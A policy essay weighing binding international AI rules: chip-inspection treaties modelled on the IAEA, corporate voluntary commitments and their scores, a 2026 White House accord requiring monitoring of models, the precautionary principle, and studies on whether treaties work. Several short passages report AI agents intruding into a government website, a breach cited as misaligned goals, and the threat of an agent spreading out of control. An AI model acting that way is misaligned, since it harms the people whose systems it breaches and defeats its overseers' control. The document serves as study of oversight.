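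Efficiency also makes the accounts less useful. A company with a million of these chips could carry out the original run in 90 days with about 3% of its capacity, and inspectors would have to account for the other 97% very accurately to notice. Two years later, a model of the same capability would take less than 0.4%. Inspectors could count the chips exactly and still be as uncertain about their use as they are about the stock of a large plutonium plant.

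A threshold can still be useful for a few years. The most capable models usually need the most computing, so inspectors would see new dangers first in the largest data centres, and governments would have some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up. Belfield accepts that his proposals depend on this pattern, and says they would be much less attractive if large efficiency gains or new ways of spreading out training broke it.

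### Copies, ordinary chips and scattered training

A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because material is missing from the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Belfield replies that although the finished model is intangible, training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, so inspectors can monitor training as they monitor uranium enrichment. His reply applies only until training ends. After that, an agency could require companies to protect the file, but it could not recall a stolen or published model.

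Critics also object that AI chips have many legitimate uses. Uranium does too, and the IAEA exists largely to distinguish power stations from weapons programmes. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. A training run for a medical model, by contrast, may look the same from outside as one for a hacking model. Rules based on the size of a run don't require inspectors to tell the two apart, but they also cover a good deal of useful research.

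A more serious difficulty is that developers could spread out the training. A developer could divide the 32,000 chips equally among ten sites, each below a threshold of, say, 5,000 chips for declaring a data centre. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but developers have already done it with smaller models. A register of individual chips would help because it would count them even if no single site held many. It would have to cover chips sold before the treaty, including smuggled ones, and US prosecutors have brought several cases over chips smuggled to China. South Africa offers some encouragement that past production can be traced. After it gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors spent about two years reconstructing from old records how much bomb-grade uranium it had produced, and they succeeded largely because the government wanted them to.

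### Companies and their secrets

An AI treaty could follow the IAEA's model even though companies, rather than states, develop most advanced AI. Private firms also own many nuclear power stations. The state signs the agreement with the IAEA and then uses its own law to make the owners let inspectors in.

Protecting companies' secrets is a bigger problem. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets. An inspector who counts fuel assemblies learns little that a competitor could use, but one with access to an unreleased AI model might be able to steal something worth billions of dollars, and governments would suspect one another of sending spies. Accascina argues that companies have reasons to cooperate, since they already submit to voluntary tests and can cite the results. This is true while the tests are voluntary and friendly governments run them, but a company might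 be less willing if the inspectors came from a country whose companies were competing with it.

### The bargain that left five states with weapons

Under an AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors would check countries that wanted to buy advanced chips, while the United States and China kept building the most capable models with little outside scrutiny. Belfield's main incentive, access to chips, could persuade Brazil or Indonesia to accept inspections. It would be less likely to persuade the United States, which already controls much of the supply, or China, which is trying hard to make its own.

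*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. But major powers have accepted strict inspection of weapons they could do without. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors to both the United States and Russia, and both say they have destroyed the stocks they declared. In each case they kept other missiles and their nuclear weapons. These precedents will be of limited use if governments come to believe that the most advanced AI has no substitute. Governments may give it up more readily if they come to see it as a danger to its owner, as a system that nobody can control would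 be.

A military exception could also make an AI inspection treaty much weaker. Under ordinary IAEA safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors, as long as it does not make explosives. Few countries have nuclear submarines, so the gap has stayed small. But nearly every large data centre could do some work for the armed forces, so under a similar exception a government could keep inspectors out of one just by claiming it was used for military work.

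## The case for binding AI rules, premise by premise

An inspector needs a rule to inspect against, and governments have not yet agreed on binding international rules for the most advanced AI. People who want such rules have to defend five premises:

1. Some serious harms from AI cross borders.
2. National laws and voluntary promises will not prevent those harms.
3. The evidence is already strong enough to justify acting.
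4. The states that matter would join, and others could check whether they complied.
5. Governments and companies would change their conduct more under a binding rule than under a nonbinding one.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines accepts something close to all five premises. More than 200 prominent individuals, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 50 organisations signed the call, published on 22 September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. Such enforcement seems to require a binding agreement, although they do not mention a treaty in that passage.

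### Harms that cross borders

Few governments deny that AI from one country can do harm in another. According to Australia's prime minister, a Californian company's AI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026. Even the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, has agreed with China on a channel for reporting incidents.

A sceptic can reply that most AI harms occur within one country. If a bank in Lyon uses a biased system to refuse loans, French courts can stop it without involving other countries. Even cross-border harm does not always require new rules on technology. Criminals have attacked foreign computers for decades, and states respond mainly with criminal law, better defences and police cooperation, partly under cybercrime treaties that do not regulate how companies build software.

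That approach relies on deterring people, or at least catching them afterwards. It works badly if no human ordered the attack, or if the damage is too great for punishment to matter. The premise is therefore a much stronger argument for international rules on a few dangers, such as an AI-designed virus or an agent that spreads out of control, than for a treaty on AI in general. António Guterres went further in September 2026, saying that "national action is essential, but global coordination is indispensable", as dpa-AFX reported. Whether he is right depends on how much national action could achieve by itself.

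### Would national laws be enough?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives three reasons for preferring international agreements to national regulation. First, one country cannot contain the harm from AI within its borders. Second, the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation. Third, competing states may neglect safety.

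The point about competition seems the most important. Suppose American law required six months of outside testing before a release and Chinese law required none. American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones and lobby for repeal, and their government might well agree. A common rule would remove this argument for repeal.

Opponents of a treaty argue that only a few countries host the leading developers, so two or three good national laws could cover nearly every dangerous model. The American government wants legislators to regulate for their own people, which would also make mistakes easier to correct. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, and other countries can see how a rule works before they copy it. Correcting a treaty requires agreement among many governments, and the technology may have changed by the time they reach it.

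This works only if the countries that host the developers pass the laws. In the United States, California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, a small sum for the largest developers.

Elsewhere there can be far fewer rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. South Africa had no relevant provisions, and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Companies build few of the most advanced models in such countries, which limits how much these gaps matter. Stricter South African law might protect South Africans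 who use a chatbot, but it would do little to change how a company in California trains one.

National law could therefore do a lot, provided the American and Chinese governments both want it to, but neither government can rely on the other's law staying in place.

### How far companies kept their promises

Governments have so far relied mostly on promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities and risks.

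Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on these commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

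The 53% figure measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from how many promises they kept. A company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private, and some signatories hardly develop models. The scores could also overstate how much companies did in response to the White House, since the six best performers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and might have done the same things anyway. The firmest conclusion is that, well over a year after most of the promises, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had said they would do.

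Companies had promised in Seoul to produce safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the original sixteen signatories had missed at least part of the commitment. Other companies signed later, and by late 2025 twelve signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

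*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal by adopting provisions that other companies have already published.

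Again, the scores don't measure compliance. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers judged documents rather than conduct. A company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

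Their most useful finding is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Companies promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, but nobody can show that a company has crossed its threshold if the company never says where that threshold is.

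Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest in the assessment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development over missing safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Advocates of binding rules predict this kind of retreat, though one company's decision does not prove a general rule.

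#### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised four layers of control:

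- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, partly to make sure that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises about who does the checking. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the auditors report to the board and doesn't mention the public. If the board doesn't publish the reports, outsiders will find it as hard to judge compliance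 as Wang and colleagues did.

The signatories also wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They evidently thought voluntary promises might not be enough, though they had American law in mind rather than a treaty.

#### Amodei's proposal for pacing

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a different combination on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

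The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without losing much to its rivals, but can lose a great deal by slowing down alone. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law unless a government allows it. Amodei's plan can therefore begin with voluntary action, but would probably need governments before it slowed any company down. He also has a commercial interest in any slowdown applying to his competitors.

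### Acting before there is proof

Advocates of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a nonbinding environmental text that governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

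This modest rule removes one excuse for waiting, but it does not require governments to ban anything, and a measure still has to be worth its cost. Some later versions are much stronger and require whoever introduces a technology to first prove that it is safe.

Irreversible harm matters because it makes regulating too little harder to correct than regulating too much. If governments require tests that turn out to be unnecessary, they can drop the requirement after two years, having lost some time and money. But they can't recall a model that a company was allowed to publish, or a virus that the model helped terrorists make. The Scientific Panel's "evidence dilemma" rests on the same reasoning.

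The best-known objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that a precaution can itself cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Delaying AI also harms people. If a model would have helped researchers find a cancer drug a year earlier, the patients who die in that year are an irreversible loss too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule delays a class of models by a year, and that 100,000 people die because new medicines arrive later. Without the rule, there is some chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, and a year of extra safety work would reduce that chance by a fifth. On average, the rule then saves more lives than the delay loses if the original chance of disaster is above 5%. If the extra work halved the chance, the threshold would be 2%. If the work didn't reduce the chance at all, no probability of disaster would justify the delay. So two people can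 agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the rule, because one of them doesn't expect the extra work to reduce the danger.

The objection is strong against a long ban, but a light measure such as a duty to report serious incidents would hardly delay any medicine. "The evidence justifies acting now" is therefore a different claim for each proposed rule, so people who argue about it in general may not be disagreeing about the same thing.

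#### Who has to prove what?

Scholefield and colleagues describe two views on the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that someone will have to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous before they intervene. He points out that current tests are poor at this, since a model that answers hard biology questions cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that nobody could dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. (He offers this as a hypothetical example.)

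Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They admit that developers cannot yet meet the ideal standard, which would include showing how a system reaches its conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Given the state of the science, whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose. Developers could release hardly any advanced models if they had to prove safety, and governments that had to prove danger could hardly act before something went badly wrong. A rule requiring outside testing and incident reports would avoid this problem, because people already know how to produce that evidence. The events of 2026 support such a rule more than they support a ban. According to Common Dreams, Yoshua Bengio called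 the Hugging Face breach "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". If he is right, governments need to know how many other cases there have been.

### Which states would have to join?

The answer depends on which models a treaty covers. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. With the chips assumed earlier for inspections, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 chips 90 days. Only a fairly small number of companies could do that, and most of them are in the United States and China. A run of 10²¹ operations would take one chip about a month. A treaty with that threshold would need nearly every country to join, and its inspectors would have to look for training runs small enough for a graduate student to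 do.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that an agreement's controls must apply wherever someone has enough capacity to break it. They call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Because training keeps getting more efficient, a treaty might work at first with only the United States and China but later need dozens of other governments. Scher and Thiergart warn that the verification methods they describe are also unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI.

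For now the two governments have accepted no limits. The September 2025 call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not done so. They will almost certainly miss the deadline, because the UN's next scheduled negotiation on AI governance is in May 2027 and is about common understandings, not enforceable prohibitions. Campaigners often set deadlines to create pressure, and missing this one would not show that red lines are a bad idea, but it would suggest that expecting a binding agreement within a year or two is too optimistic.

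#### Starting with a few states

Some people would therefore begin with a small agreement. Scholefield and colleagues note that several proposals describe a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI puts the United States and China first, followed by the EU. An agreement can also be narrow in subject, like the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons that Amodei suggested to the Security Council.

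A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would restrict terrorists and rogue laboratories more than the big AI companies, so almost every state could support it, but it would do little about loss of control over AI. A deal between two or three states on how they train their largest models would address loss of control more directly, but it would give nearly everyone else no say.

A treaty that needs every important state to ratify it can be delayed for a very long time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them never have. A treaty that goes ahead without the important states doesn't bind them. The landmine ban still achieved a good deal without the United States, Russia and China because many other countries had mines to give up, but few other countries have frontier AI projects.

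Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers could exceed a computing threshold only with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes, so much of the plan could start soon. The power to order a pause would be difficult to establish, because each government would have to let the network stop one of its own companies.

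### Do treaties work?

Lawyers and campaigners tend to assume that a binding rule is worth more than a promise. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined whether treaties achieve their aims at all. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 studies that were good enough for a joint statistical analysis.

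Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime or security treaties, taking each group as a whole. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

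The researchers looked at four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement means a specific sanction from a court, a committee or another legal authority. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

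This counts against plans modelled on the IAEA, since inspection is a form of oversight. The IAEA depends on the Security Council for serious penalties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, does too, and that this led to deadlock over Syria's use of such weapons. An AI treaty would need penalties that no veto could block, and trade restrictions are the obvious option. Scholefield and colleagues credit Robert Trager and others with the plan to certify countries instead of inspecting projects. Under that plan, certified countries would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That would make an AI treaty more like the kind that works. But a few countries could much more easily impose such a penalty on Portugal than on the United States or China.

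The timing of treaties' effects is a problem for the whole argument. Studies found larger effects around the signing of a treaty. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman writes that ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none. If negotiation and publicity produce most of the effect, legal force may add very little.

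#### Why AI may be different

The study shows how treaties performed but does not compare them with nonbinding declarations of the same content, which might have achieved even less. It therefore does not directly test whether making an agreement binding matters.

There are other reasons for caution. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and often sign when they have already decided to change, which could explain part of the effect at signing. To combine such different studies, the researchers converted the results into a statistic that measures how clearly an effect differs from zero but doesn't directly measure its size. Averages also hide exceptions such as the ozone treaty, an environmental treaty whose parties phased out CFCs.

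An AI treaty would probably be easier to apply than many of the treaties in the study in the sense that it would have to change the behavior of fewer people. A human rights treaty has to change how thousands of police officers and officials behave in each country, whereas a treaty on the largest AI models would concern a few companies, and chips, which inspectors can count. But its success would be harder to measure, because its main purpose would be to prevent a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Researchers could measure whether companies let testers in, but not how many catastrophes the treaty had prevented.

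#### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law say that governments can agree on it faster and that more countries will take part. The summits support both claims, since the New Delhi declaration attracted far more governments within weeks than the Council of Europe's AI treaty has in two years. Some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review would therefore strengthen the existing initiatives, and expect nonbinding commitments and shared norms to prepare the way for firmer agreements.

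Soft commitments on AI have already begun to harden. Safety frameworks, which companies first promised voluntarily, are now part of Californian law and of the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

Voluntary commitments do not always become binding rules, though. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, but his successor's administration rescinded it, and the promises remain voluntary. A law can also weaken the commitment it is meant to strengthen. If California fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a good reason to make the next version vaguer.

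Soft law also works best when compliance is cheap. Publishing a framework costs a company little, but holding back a finished model for six months could cost it billions. The treaty study does not clearly show whether legal force would help when compliance is that expensive, though its enforcement result suggests that legal force without penalties might not.

### Which premises carry the disagreement?

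The main disputes are about premises 2 and 4. The American government rejects premise 2 because it thinks national oversight and the companies' own controls can deal with the danger. The signatories of the Red Lines call accept premise 2 and hope that enough pressure will make premise 4 true. Amodei seems to accept much of premise 2, but he starts with measures that do not require any state to join anything. People who want to start with a small agreement accept premise 4 for a few states but doubt it for all 193 UN members.

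Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. People argue sharply over premise 3, but many of these arguments are about how burdensome a particular rule is, and they become milder when the burden is small. Premise 5 has the weakest evidence on either side. It also depends on premise 4, because a binding rule will not change much if the United States and China stay out.

A government can therefore believe every warning in the Scientific Panel's reports and still oppose a treaty. It may trust its own regulators or expect its rival to cheat, and the Panel's evidence about AI systems cannot show whether either judgment is right.
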